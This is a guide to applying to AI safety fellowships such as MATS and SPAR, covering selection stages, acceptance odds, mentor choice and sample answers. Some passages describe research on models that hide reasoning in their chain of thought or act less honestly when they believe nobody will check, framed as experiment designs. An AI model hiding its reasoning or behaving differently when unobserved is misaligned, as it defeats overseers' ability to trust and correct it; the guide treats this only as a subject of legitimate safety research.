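# How to write a strong application to MATS, SPAR and similar AI safety research fellowships

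## How MATS and SPAR select people

AI safety research fellowships are short programs for people who want to help reduce the risks of advanced AI, most of whom have done little of that work so far. Each participant spends about three months on one research project with an experienced researcher, called a mentor. MATS and SPAR are two of the largest. In both, mentors have the main say in whom to accept, but applicants reach them through different processes.

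### The two programs

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a full-time program. Most of its fellows, called "scholars" in older sources, spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, or in London. For the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a 40-hour week and a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total. MATS also covers travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. It offered up to $8,000 a month in computing power for non-technical research and up to $16,000 a month for technical research. It allows remote work or a 20-hour week only case by case. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, that cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the most of each to that date. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply to stay another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply succeed.

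SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, takes much less time each week. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a three-month remote program that takes 5 to 20 hours a week. Kairos, a nonprofit that builds training programs for AI safety, runs it twice a year. SPAR has not normally paid its participants, whom it calls mentees. A 2025 listing, Effective Altruism's *Mentor*, called it a volunteer program, and in mid-2026 Kairos' *Head of SPAR* job advertisement listed mentee stipends as an idea still under consideration. A project can apply for up to $30,000 for research costs. Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

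A MATS fellow normally runs an independent project, which the fellow and mentor scope together in the first weeks, and can expect about an hour of the mentor's time each week. A SPAR mentee joins a project that the mentor has already designed. Selection mostly reflects this difference. MATS puts considerable effort into testing research judgement, while a SPAR mentor often wants one particular skill.

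The programs' formal entry requirements look similar. MATS is open to people of any nationality who will be 18 by the start date, and it does not require experience in AI safety. Its fellows range from undergraduates to senior engineers and policymakers. In practice, MATS looks for more than the formal requirements. MATS (2026) said its ideal applicant for Summer 2026 knows the field about as well as someone who has finished a BlueDot Impact course on AI safety, and has either research experience, generally at postgraduate level, or a background suited to AI governance. It still encouraged people who did not fit this description to apply.

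SPAR takes undergraduates through to mid-career professionals, and many of its mentees have never done research. It looks for mentors with about as much experience as a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow. MATS recommends SPAR to people who need research experience, so SPAR often comes first. Someone can do both in the same year, since SPAR's spring round ended on 16 May 2026 and MATS's summer cohort began in June.

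### The MATS process for Winter 2027

MATS sorts its research into tracks and streams. A track is a broad area, and Winter 2027 had seven: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Founding and Field-Building, and Biosecurity. A stream is one or more mentors within a track who share a research agenda. Applicants choose any number of tracks at the first stage, then any number of streams at the second stage within the tracks where they advanced.

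The **general application** to MATS ran from 18 August to 6 September 2026. Applicants described their background, wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words each, took a 20-minute reasoning test and named two referees. The test covers numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning, and MATS says it needs no special preparation. Some tracks added one to three questions of their own.

A reader can learn from the application what the applicant has done, how clearly they write and why they want to do the work. The test also helps readers compare applicants from different backgrounds, such as a physicist and a lawyer. Research ability is much harder to judge. A few hundred words on a past project can show that the applicant understands it, but not how many of the good decisions in it were theirs. Published work helps because a reader can check it, and MATS advises applicants to build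 visible evidence such as papers, blog posts and open-source code.

**Central assessments.** Applicants who advance in the Empirical track, which covers experimental research, next take one or two standardized assessments. These cover technical implementation and research taste, meaning judgement about which problems to choose, which experiments to run and when to change direction. The coding assessment takes 3 to 5 hours. A standard task lets applicants without a well-known university or employer show their skill. But a few hours of work can't show how someone responds when an experiment has failed for two weeks, and a standard task shows little about fit with a particular mentor. Applicants in the other six tracks skip these assessments and move on to choosing streams.

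**Choice of streams.** Applicants now apply to individual streams and rank them. Each stream has its own mentor questions, which usually require short answers and occasionally a longer research proposal. Good answers show that the applicant understands the mentor's agenda and can reason within it, but they are weaker evidence that the applicant could do the research.

MATS contacts referees for only some of the applicants who reach this second stage, and sends them a form instead of asking for a letter. A referee who has supervised an applicant for months can describe their persistence and reliability, which short tests don't capture well. But referees tend to like the people who name them, and some have few other researchers to compare the applicant with.

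**Mentor review.** From October to early November, mentors read the applications to their streams. Many also hold interviews, where they can ask why an applicant made a particular choice, or set a work test, which is a timed or bounded task such as a small experiment or a proposal. This stage resembles the actual research more closely than any other part of the process. The amount of work required can vary widely between streams in the same round.

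**Matching.** Each mentor ranks the applicants they would like to work with. MATS combines these rankings with the applicants' own rankings of streams and sends each successful applicant a single offer in early to mid-November. If two mentors want the same applicant, using both sets of rankings means the offer can come from the stream she prefers, leaving the other mentor free to take someone else. Ranking a stream highly cannot make up for a lack of interest from its mentor. MATS does not spell out how it combines the rankings, so applicants have little basis for ranking tactically, and an honest order is the sensible default.

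### Odds, rules and the next round

MATS puts its acceptance rate at about 4 to 7%. If that range held for the 120 fellows of Summer 2026, roughly 1,700 to 3,000 people applied. The rate is an average across very different tracks and streams, so it is a poor estimate of any one person's chances.

Applicants may not use language models to write any part of the application unless a specific form or work test explicitly permits it, and that permission applies only to that form or test. MATS monitors for unpermitted use and may disqualify applicants for it.

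Earlier rejections do not count against applicants. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. It has also added an Autumn cohort, so the wait to reapply is shorter than it used to be. The application deadlines in 2026 were 18 January, 7 June and 6 September.

Applications for Summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026, and the program runs from 1 June to 20 August 2027. As of 5 December, MATS had announced these dates, but its application page still showed the stages for Winter 2027. The best guess is that the summer stages will be broadly the same, but applicants should check them and the deadline once the form opens.

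### Why older accounts describe a different process

Much of the advice from former applicants predates the central assessments. For the Winter 2026 cohort, which recruited in 2025, MATS's page *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* said that applicants would submit a short pre-application and then apply to each stream separately. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained AI model), had an earlier deadline than the other mentors. For Summer 2026, applicants began with a general application that took one to two hours. The coding tests, work tests and interviews that followed varied by mentor and stream. By Winter 2027, MATS was evaluating applicants centrally before any mentor reviewed them.

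For applicants, the main change is the order of the stages. Under the older system, someone with an unusual background could tailor their whole application to the one mentor likely to value it. Now they generally have to pass a broader screen first. Older advice on answering a mentor's questions still applies to the later stages.

### How SPAR differs

People apply directly to SPAR projects, which mentors propose, rather than to tracks or streams. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in Spring 2026. Each application includes general questions and questions from the project's mentor. SPAR's *Advice for applying* explains that each project application is evaluated independently and that the mentor, not the SPAR team, chooses whom to shortlist. SPAR tells mentors that they can decide what to ask and can take as many mentees as they are excited about, or none.

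Rejection by one mentor therefore doesn't lower an applicant's chance with the next, and in SPAR's own figures, acceptance is higher among people who apply to more projects. The drawback is that standards vary. One mentor may care most about experience with a particular programming library, another about clear policy writing, and a strong applicant can be rejected for having the wrong skills for a project. Mentors in the Spring 2026 round also reviewed applications as they arrived, so popular projects could fill before the deadline.

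The rise in applications may be changing this. Kairos says the volume has forced it to automate large parts of its operations and screening, but doesn't specify how much of that applies to SPAR. Mentors still choose whom to accept, but they may not read a careless application patiently.

SPAR's latest round, Fall 2026, closed to mentees on 18 August, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The previous spring round, which is the best guide to the next one, took applications from 17 December 2025 to 14 January 2026, sent decisions in the first week of February and began research on 16 February. If the Spring 2027 round follows the same calendar, it would open at about the same time as MATS Summer 2027, and anyone applying to both would have to write both applications in the same few weeks.

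## Applying to SPAR projects and choosing mentors

Each SPAR mentor chooses applicants separately, so an applicant's chances depend heavily on which projects they pick. A round offers far more projects than anyone could apply to carefully.

### Choosing projects

The best place to start is the skills a mentor names. SPAR suggests searching the project descriptions for words like "PyTorch" or "law". Projects can need very different skills. On SPAR's Spring 2026 list, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun, of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to detect harmful intent in an AI agent from its internal activity, before it acts. Janika Schmitt, of Sentinel Bio, wanted to draw lessons from other kinds of regulation for the screening of synthetic DNA orders. An excellent programmer or regulatory lawyer might suit one of these projects but be little help on the other.

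When SPAR opened its Spring 2026 round, it encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every criterion, because many past mentees hadn't. Applicants who fall short on a criterion can consider whether they could start the work anyway. A project that consists of training models probably needs someone who has trained one before, but an applicant who hasn't read the mentor's recent papers can read them within a week.

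A project's popularity also affects an applicant's chances. In Fall 2025, SPAR's most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five. If both mentors had taken two people, the average applicant's chance would have been under 1% for the first project and 40% for the second. The real gap was probably smaller, since a mentor with five applicants may take nobody, and some projects attract few people because they need a rare skill. Such a project is an excellent choice for someone who has that skill. SPAR puts a "Fewer applications" badge on less competitive projects and lets applicants filter for it. The badge attracts applicants, so it's worth checking early and more than once.

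Well-known mentors and organizations usually get the most applicants. SPAR advises applying to them if the project appeals to you, and to others as well.

The supply of projects also varies by subject. SPAR (2025) listed just over 80 projects for Fall 2025, more than 30 of them related to AI policy, so people without a technical background had plenty to choose from. Most technical projects across fellowships involve hands-on experiments with AI models, and far fewer involve mathematical theory. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) compared the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each project or stream by research theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on which research areas the field should train new researchers in.

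Counting the projects in each theme is a good way to learn what senior researchers currently care about, but a poor way to estimate the odds of getting in. A theme with many projects may also have more applicants per project, and one mentor may take five mentees while another takes one. For someone choosing between two themes they like equally, the badges are more useful than the project count.

### How many applications to send

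SPAR published its Fall 2025 acceptance rates by the number of projects each person applied to. A person counts as accepted if at least one mentor accepted them. The last column below is an estimate of the chance that any single application succeeded.

| Applications sent | Accepted by at least one mentor | Number assumed for the estimate | Implied chance per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 1.5 | about 9% |
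| 3–5 | 20% | 4 | about 5% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 8 | about 5% |

The estimate assumes that mentors decide independently. If each application has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the bottom row, 67% of people had no successful applications, and we assume each person submitted eight. Solving (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.67 gives a *p* of about 5%.

People who applied to more projects were more likely to get in, but each of their applications was less likely to succeed. If the 9% chance in the top row had held for each of eight applications, about 52% of those applicants would have got in, rather than 33%. One likely reason is that people apply first to the projects that suit them best, so later ones are weaker matches. They may also have less time for each answer. The 52% figure also assumes that mentors' decisions are independent, but an applicant whose general answers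 put off one mentor will probably put off others.

The figures also don't prove that sending more applications causes success. People who send eight may have more experience, a wider range of skills or more motivation to get in, and would then do better even if they sent only two. The bias could also run the other way, if weaker applicants apply widely because they expect to be rejected. To separate these effects, SPAR would have to compare similar people who sent different numbers of applications, and the published rates don't include that comparison.

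Still, an extra application should help somewhat, because it gives the applicant another chance. Taken at face value, the table suggests that each application beyond the first one or two added about three percentage points. That is worth an hour or two of work for most people, provided the extra application doesn't make the others worse. About five careful applications is a reasonable target, and anyone with more time and more good matches should send more. Some projects set no questions of their own, so applying to them takes very little extra work.

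Current odds are probably lower than the table suggests. SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants in Fall 2025, but Kairos's more recent figures imply roughly one place for every ten people, if each of the 6,000 applications came from a different person. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites a May 2026 estimate of close to 20% for part-time remote programs and 3–10% for selective full-time ones, but 20% now looks optimistic for SPAR.

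### Choosing a mentor

The most important difference between mentors is the role they offer. Some want an engineer to run experiments they have already planned. Others want an assistant to help develop their ideas, or a nearly independent researcher to find new questions in their area. In the summer 2023 MATS cohort, some participants struggled at the start because they were waiting for direction from mentors who expected them to find their own. Others were given a project and would have liked more freedom. SPAR mentees join ready-made projects, so they can usually expect less freedom than MATS fellows.

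Some mentors describe the role openly. MATS's *Team Shard* page, for example, says that fellows should mostly work things out for themselves between meetings, though they can ask for help at any time, and that the mentors will talk through project ideas with each fellow. This arrangement would suit someone who already has some research experience, but could be miserable for someone who wants close supervision.

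A mentor's availability is easier to measure. SPAR tells mentors to expect 2 to 10 hours of supervision a week. A mentor who spends two hours on four mentees has half an hour for each. Comments on drafts and quick replies to messages can matter as much as meetings, especially in a remote program. Remote mentees can also hide a lack of progress more easily, and many people do when they are embarrassed about being stuck. SPAR requires regular written reports, which helps, but mentees still have to be honest in them.

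Which feedback style and standards suit an applicant is partly a matter of taste. Some mentors say directly that an experiment was a waste of time, others wait for the mentee to ask, and some rarely praise anyone. Some expect a publication and long hours, which someone with a full-time job should know before accepting.

Reading one or two of a mentor's papers helps applicants judge which parts of the project the mentor has the expertise to help with. But programs choose mentors mainly for their research, so an impressive list of papers is weak evidence that someone is good at supervising beginners.

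Former mentees are the best people to ask about a mentor. Most will probably answer a short, personal message if the questions are specific. An applicant might write: "I'm thinking of applying to work with Dr Lee. How often did you meet, and did she comment on drafts between meetings? Did you choose your own question or work on hers? Is there anyone you'd advise not to apply?" The last question lets a former mentee mention a drawback without criticizing the mentor.

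Mentors will often answer questions too, particularly if the answer would decide whether someone applies. Their public posts and comments give some idea of what they care about and how they treat people who disagree. Second-hand impressions are less reliable but can still help applicants compare mentors.

Researching ten mentors for 20 minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, on top of the time needed to write the application. It makes sense to rule out most projects based on skills and subject first, then research only the remaining mentors. Applicants can leave questions about feedback style for an interview.

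### Status and ambition

Researchers disagree about which mistake applicants tend to make when choosing projects and mentors. One argued that undergraduates and new graduate students overvalue ambitious projects and a mentor's status and connections. On this view, a good first project should teach skills that will be useful later and contribute at least a little to the field, but otherwise be as easy as possible. For example, a beginner could repeat a published experiment and carefully study what happens when the model's design changes. This can quickly make them one of the few people who know that subject well, even though it sounds dull. The researcher also advised ignoring a mentor's status unless it came from excellent research.

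Another researcher thought that new students at top computer science departments are often not ambitious enough. Many of them needed a paper to be admitted, so they have already learned to pick safe, straightforward projects. But the researcher agreed that many early MATS participants had been too ambitious.

The case for an easy project is stronger for SPAR because mentees have so little time. At 5 hours a week, a 13-week round comes to 65 hours, less than two weeks of full-time work, and even at 20 hours a week it comes to only six and a half weeks. A mentee who spends that time on a modest question may well finish with something to show the next mentor. Someone who already has a finished paper needs that less and can take more risk.

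### Answering the questions

SPAR's general questions cover background and interests, and its main advice is to answer them specifically. "ML experience" could mean a weekend course or five years at Google, so an applicant should name the models and tools they have used and describe what they did with them. Similarly, "I follow discussions and read papers" is much more convincing if the applicant names a paper and explains what they took from it.

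Mentors' questions can be quite technical. *LessWrong interpretability research* (2025), a blog post by someone preparing to answer six application questions, quotes one project on "encoded reasoning". Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the project's mentors wanted to know whether a model might hide part of its real reasoning in that text. Their questions began with a definition from a 2023 paper by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, so anyone who answered without reading the paper would have been at a clear disadvantage.

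Suppose a mentor on a project like this asks for an experiment that would test whether a model hides its reasoning. Here is an invented weak answer:

> I would use interpretability techniques to compare the model's chain of thought with what is happening inside it. I would test several models on a range of benchmarks and look for unfaithful reasoning. This is important because we need to be able to trust AI systems. I have a strong background in machine learning and would be excited to explore this further.

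Nothing here is false, but the mentor can't tell what the applicant would do on the first day, or what result would count as hidden reasoning. A better answer might be:

> I would test whether the exact wording of a model's reasoning carries information beyond its meaning. Lanham et al. reworded an older model's reasoning and found that its accuracy barely changed, but newer models have had much more training in reasoning, which could have taught them to use wording in ways a human reader would miss. I would choose 300 maths problems that a reasoning model usually gets right with its chain of thought and wrong without it. A second model would reword each chain of thought, keeping every step but leaving out the final answer. The first model would then answer from the original reasoning, also without the final answer, and from the reworded version. If accuracy were 90% with the original and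 88% with the rewording, I would conclude that the wording matters little on these problems. If it fell to 60%, the cause could be hidden information or bad rewording, so I would check 50 examples by hand and give both versions to a different model. If only the first model did worse with the rewording, I would take hidden information more seriously. Developers look for dangerous behavior partly by reading a model's reasoning, and a large drop would suggest that they could read all of it and still miss something important.

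This answer covers what SPAR asks for when an applicant proposes an experiment: the reason for it, the data they expect, how they would interpret the data and how the result would help AI safety. The third paragraph is probably the most valuable, because many applicants can propose an experiment but far fewer notice that the result they hope for could have a boring explanation. The answer also gives the mentor something to discuss in an interview. If the form allows only 150 words, the applicant should keep the comparison and the alternative explanation and shorten everything else.

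### Evidence from rejected applications

SPAR hasn't published a breakdown of why mentors reject applicants. The closest evidence comes from applications to BlueDot Impact's courses, where selectors looked for people who would use what they learned rather than people who could carry out a particular project.

In a review of one round of its AI governance course, BlueDot Impact (2024) found that 37% of rejected applicants were too vague about how the course would help them do useful work. Another 32% had misunderstood what the course was for, 17% had an overly complicated plan and 6% gave goals that contradicted each other. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) covers a technical course from the same year, where 54% were too vague and 35% had misunderstood the focus. Only 3% had described their achievements unclearly, and 2% had given none.

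For the technical course, BlueDot used a language model to sort the rejections into categories and then checked random samples. It did this after making its decisions, so the categories were not the official reasons for rejection. The counts also leave out accepted applications. If many of those were vague too, vagueness may have mattered less than the percentages suggest.

Even so, both common mistakes have close equivalents in SPAR applications. The first, misunderstanding the course, is much like sending a mentor an answer about AI safety in general when the project is about one narrow problem. The second is being vague. BlueDot's invented example of a vague application is full of hopes to be at the forefront of safe AI, and could have come from almost anyone. One of BlueDot's strong examples is an actuary who wants to move into AI governance and has spent an afternoon building a spreadsheet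 to estimate cybersecurity risks from AI. Even that small project shows that the actuary has tried the work and liked it.

In a separate review of about 1,000 applications to its Technical AI Safety course, BlueDot Impact found that many rejected applicants lacked technical preparation or hadn't shown enough commitment. Reading and watching videos counted for less than making something, such as a small neural network or a written explanation of a technical idea.

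BlueDot's style advice applies to almost any application. Reviewers may not recognize a module code or the initials of an obscure journal, and often can't find them by searching. It is better to explain one achievement properly than to list six, and to write in plain English than to try to sound impressive.

### One application to SPAR

One applicant to the Fall 2025 round recorded spending eight hours applying to five projects, two of which had no questions of their own. Two mentors then invited them to interviews of about half an hour each, which focused on the project and on what the applicant had written. Anyone who submits an answer they don't fully understand, or can't remember a month later, therefore risks struggling to discuss it in an interview. Rereading the answers beforehand is an easy precaution.

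SPAR then told the applicant that every project had rejected them. Soon afterwards, both mentors asked the applicant whether they had got in, and were surprised to hear that they hadn't. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. The applicant contacted Kairos, which runs SPAR, and was then able to join.

SPAR says that mentors often have more strong applicants than places, and that the difference between the people they accept and reject can be small. Rejected applicants can try again next round, when there will be different mentors and projects. Most rejections are not mistakes, and arguing with them is rarely a good idea. But if a mentor has said they want to work with an applicant who is then rejected, the applicant can reasonably send a short, polite message to the mentor or to SPAR.

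## Showing research ability to MATS mentors

MATS fellows run their own projects, so mentors want people who can keep research going with about an hour of help a week. Earlier work is the best evidence of this and the part of an application that people can improve months in advance.

### Earlier work

MATS says its mentors look for people who learn quickly, do strong research and produce meaningful results. Papers, posts and code can show this, and MATS suggests self-directed research for people who need more experience.

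For technical applicants, SPAR recommends independent research and ARENA, a training curriculum in the engineering skills that AI safety research needs. SPAR also calls replicating a paper a solid start. Replication suits beginners because the published result shows roughly what they should find, and working out why their own numbers differ is already research. Rerunning the original code shows much less research ability. A good replication also changes something, such as by using a newer model or testing a case the paper left out.

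Policy applicants need writing samples. SPAR suggests choosing an AI policy topic for a class paper or starting a blog. It also points to Holden Karnofsky's "learning by writing", a method of writing down a tentative answer early and revising it while reading. According to MATS's *Policy and Governance* page, the main requirement is clear reasoning and writing, and past fellows have come from fields as different as law, history and journalism.

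Michael Chen, a mentor in that track, wants people who can finish research independently and who ideally have written relevant papers. The topics on his MATS page include SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Someone without a paper could write 1,500 words on how the two differ on one requirement, such as reporting serious incidents, and what a company would need to do to meet both. That would probably be a better sample than a 6,000-word overview of AI regulation, because it has to reach a conclusion and a mentor can read it in under ten minutes.

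### What different streams want

In the Empirical track, its largest, MATS wants people who can design and run experiments on AI models and quickly decide what to try next. They should also be able to explain why the work would reduce serious risks, not just why it's worth publishing. MATS gives education and seniority less weight in this track than in others.

Several streams stress speed. MATS's *Anthropic* page asks for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", and its *Redwood Research* page asks for fast experimental work, strong quantitative reasoning and the ability to talk thoughtfully about AI safety. Applicants can give some evidence of speed by stating how many hours a project took.

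A folder of quick experiments would help much less in an application to a theory stream, where a clear write-up of a proof would be better evidence. For one such stream, MATS requires the mathematical ability of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university and treats basic machine learning engineering as an optional extra.

Stephen Casper, who mentors technical work on AI governance, looks for persistence. On MATS's *Stephen Casper* page, Casper calls it a strong positive sign when an undergraduate pursues side projects that no course or employer required. Casper also values experience taking a project from first idea to publication. An applicant whose projects came only from classes and internships could finish one small project of their own before applying.

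### Making a project easy to judge

A researcher who has reviewed MATS applications advises applicants to assume that readers will at first spend only a few minutes on each one. This advice probably predates MATS's central assessments, but it still applies whenever a mentor has many applications to read.

The reviewer mainly recommends giving most of the space to one or two impressive projects. Given a list of seven, the reviewer would look properly at only one or two, which might not be the best ones. Applicants can mention an important project in both the résumé and a written answer, in case the reader skips one. Long answers are fine if they have a clear structure, but readers skim more as answers get longer.

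The reviewer also assumes by default that résumés make projects sound better than they were, so a link to the code helps. The README, the page that introduces a code repository, should explain what the project found and include the main plot, so a reader can quickly see that the applicant ran real experiments. Applicants should also link to unpublished papers and private code, and can ask readers not to share them. "Available on request" rarely works, because this reviewer would seldom ask unless they were already seriously considering an offer.

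Suppose an applicant's résumé contains this invented entry:

> **LLM deception research.** Used PyTorch and interpretability methods to investigate deception in large language models, achieving strong results. Code available on request.

A mentor can't tell what the applicant tested, what "strong" means or whether someone else made all the decisions. The same project could look like this:

> **Does a lie detector still work when a sentence contains "not"?** I did this project alone in April–May 2026, in about 50 hours. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. I replicated a published probe that separates true statements from false ones, then tested it on statements containing "not". Accuracy fell from 94% to 57% (guessing would get 50%). Adding 200 of these statements to the training data raised it to 89%. I adapted the training code from the original paper and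 wrote the rest. The code and main plot are at [link].

Now the mentor can compare the numbers with the plot and ask why the accuracy fell. The applicant also says which code someone else wrote, so the rest of the entry is easier to believe. The finding is modest, but the applicant noticed a way the probe might fail, tested it and tried a fix.

Applicants should also say how broad their interests are. A detailed example about lie detectors shows knowledge of the field, but a mentor who works on monitoring AI agents may wrongly rule out someone who writes about nothing else. The applicant could add, "I'd most like to work on detecting dishonesty, but I'd also be happy with any project on monitoring or evaluations."

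The reviewer warned that other mentors may disagree with some of these tips, and that having and demonstrating the right skills matters more than following them.

### Three applicants' results

Three applicants published detailed records of their time and results. One applied for Summer 2024, another for Autumn 2026, and the third in the 2025–26 season. The third is the person who joined SPAR after receiving a rejection by mistake.

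| | Summer 2024 | 2025–26 season | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant earlier work | A safety benchmark and evaluations at METR | A red-teaming internship and a paper outside AI safety | Three papers, none on machine learning |
| Hours spent on MATS | 31 | 22 | 35–40 |
| Coding test | Reused an earlier score | 600/600 | 435/600 |
| Interviews | 12 | None recorded, but one work test | 1 |
| Offers from MATS mentors | 5 | 0 | 1 |

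The Summer 2024 applicant had an unusually strong record. They had helped build a benchmark for "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and had worked at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. Mentors asked about these two projects far more than about the applicant's software engineering or survey paper on AI deception. MATS had rejected them in earlier rounds. In hindsight, the applicant thought a lack of exciting safety research had probably hurt them more than applying to too few mentors.

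The 2025–26 applicant did well on every scored part of the application. A mentor they hadn't applied to thought they might be a good fit and asked them to write a research proposal as a three-hour work test, but they didn't get an offer. They then got into Astra, a similar fellowship at the Constellation research center in Berkeley. Astra accepted the same coding score and references, and added a five-hour assessment in which applicants formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a presentation.

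By contrast, Astra rejected the Autumn 2026 applicant, as did eight of the nine MATS streams they applied to, but the OpenAI safety team's stream accepted them. Fit and luck clearly matter a lot, and one program's rejection is fairly weak evidence of what another will decide.

### Coding tests

The 2025–26 applicant's coding test required them to repeatedly change and extend their own code. They recommend practising writing code that is easy to reorganize. They also reported that the average MATS applicant scored 540, and that some people got in with 480 or 500 while most people with full marks did not get in. These figures are hearsay, and MATS hasn't confirmed them.

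The test had changed by Autumn 2026. The applicant from that round had about an hour and a half to write ways of evaluating a language model's output, and found the instructions confusing. They scored 435, which looked low next to the scores other people had posted on Reddit, though those posts are also hearsay. In a separate test of research taste, about as long, they read about a fictional situation involving AI, then had to propose hypotheses and an order in which to investigate them. The applicant thought this test rewarded people who could ignore irrelevant details and avoid overconfidence. They didn't think either test was easy to prepare for.

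An applicant could therefore be rejected with a perfect score or accepted with a fairly low one. Someone from MATS also said in an online discussion that the program doesn't want to rely too heavily on coding scores or publication counts. A good objection to timed tests in that discussion was that senior engineers often think for a while before writing any code.

A low test score may be riskier now. The Autumn 2026 applicant had about a week to complete both the tests and the stream applications, but for Winter 2027 MATS put the tests first, so a poor result could end an application before any mentor saw it. People who rarely program without AI help should probably practise doing so, unless the test's instructions allow AI help.

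### Interviews

Most of the Summer 2024 applicant's interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, although one took 75. They most often discussed how to investigate a question the mentor planned to work on, and mentors often asked follow-up questions to make the applicant's ideas more concrete. Some also asked about career plans or machine learning, and a few simply offered to answer questions. Nobody asked the applicant to describe a time they had overcome a challenge, or to recite a formula.

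The Autumn 2026 applicant had one 25-minute interview. The interviewer had sent a paper the day before, and the applicant gave a short presentation on it before discussing their own research interests. Preparing the presentation carefully helped, but the applicant had partly forgotten their written answer when the interviewer brought it up. The 2025–26 applicant made the same mistake in an Astra interview.

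Both MATS interviewees regretted spending so long on mentors' old papers. In the Autumn 2026 interview the papers never came up, and some of the Summer 2024 mentors had moved on to unrelated questions. Reading one or two recent papers is probably enough. The remaining time is better spent practising discussing research ideas aloud, ideally with a friend who keeps asking what could go wrong.

For example, a mentor might ask how to test whether a model is less honest when it thinks nobody will check its answers. An applicant could suggest asking it factual questions, with and without a warning that an expert will review its answers. The mentor might reply that the warning could make the model try harder. A good next step would be a test in which the model already knows the honest answer. The model could play a salesperson who knows that a product has a fault, and a customer could ask directly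 whether it has one. If the model admits the fault only when it expects a check, lack of effort is a much less likely explanation. The first idea doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the applicant can improve it when the mentor finds a problem.

Some interviews are very competitive. One mentor told the Summer 2024 applicant that they were interviewing nine of about 200 candidates for a single place. Other mentors don't interview at all. Neel Nanda, for instance, relies mainly on a 12-to-20-hour research task.

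### How much written answers matter

The Summer 2024 applicant concluded that written answers mattered less than they had expected. They answered questions for 13 mentors, not counting two who sent follow-up questions, and only three of the 13 offered interviews. One of their five offers came from a mentor whose questions they hadn't had time to answer. But the Autumn 2026 applicant thought written answers were extremely important, especially for someone with little AI safety experience. They got the impression during their interview that their answer was the main reason they had been invited.

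Both accounts may be right. The Summer 2024 applicant's research had probably persuaded some mentors before they read any answers. The Autumn 2026 applicant had research experience, but not in machine learning, so their answers had to show that they could think about AI safety.

The Summer 2024 applicant also spent much less time per mentor, roughly 35 minutes (six or seven hours for about 11 mentors), while the Autumn 2026 applicant spent about two and a half hours per stream (20 to 25 hours for nine streams). It isn't surprising that the quick answers made less difference than the careful ones. The selection process had changed too, and people who get offers are probably more likely to write about their applications, so three personal accounts can't settle the question. A better test would compare mentors' scores for applicants with similar records but answers of different quality.

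Until someone does that, applicants with little relevant research should assume their answers matter a lot. Applicants with a strong safety project can spend less time on their answers.

The Autumn 2026 applicant recommends applying to three to five streams. They wrote about 1,000 words for one stream that didn't especially interest them, and regretted it. They say MATS advised that applying to more streams doesn't improve results much. This differs from SPAR's advice to apply widely, but MATS answers can take much longer, and the applicant had only about a week. If they did it again, they would spend about 12 hours on stream applications, enough for three hours on each of four streams.

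They also suggest avoiding widely discussed topics and follow-up experiments that a paper has already proposed. The second suggestion is stronger, because repeating a paper's idea shows little of the applicant's judgement, while a popular topic can still work if the applicant has something new to say about it. Their successful answer named the models and evaluations they would use and explained how early results would change the plan.

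Applying to streams with several mentors is a good use of limited time. A single application to the Anthropic stream, for example, goes to all of its mentors.

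## Applying to Neel Nanda's MATS stream with a research task

Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Applicants to his MATS stream carry out a short original research project. His process runs alongside the ordinary MATS process, so figures for other streams are a poor guide to his. For this reason, *MATS fellow selection*, a statistical analysis of several rounds of applications, leaves his stream out of its comparisons between streams.

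### The task and the two phases

For the round that closed on 29 August 2025, applicants chose their own interpretability problem and spent about 12 hours on it, with a limit of 20. They submitted a write-up of what they learned, and could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. General learning didn't count towards the limit, so a beginner could work through tutorials first. Applicants could also submit interpretability research they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard.

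About 32 people then entered a paid, five-week online "exploration phase". They spent the first three weeks part-time on learning and small projects, and the last two full-time on a research sprint in pairs. The sprint largely decided which eight or so went on to the 12-week in-person research phase, where each pair wrote a paper and met Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

Roughly three in four people in the exploration phase therefore don't reach the research phase with Nanda. In MATS 8.0, the summer 2025 cohort, five of those who didn't advance found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. For Summer 2026, MATS said that Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, would also interview people from the sprint whom Nanda didn't take.

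The next round, for Summer 2026, again had two phases, with about 32 people planned for the first and eight for the second. Applications were due on 23 December 2025 (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). As of 5 December 2026, MATS's *Neel Nanda* page describes his interests and his wish to take more fellows, but gives no task or deadline for Summer 2027. His deadline may again come early, so it is worth checking now rather than waiting for the general application to open on 17 December.

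### What Nanda looks for

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant forms a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains clearly what the evidence supports.

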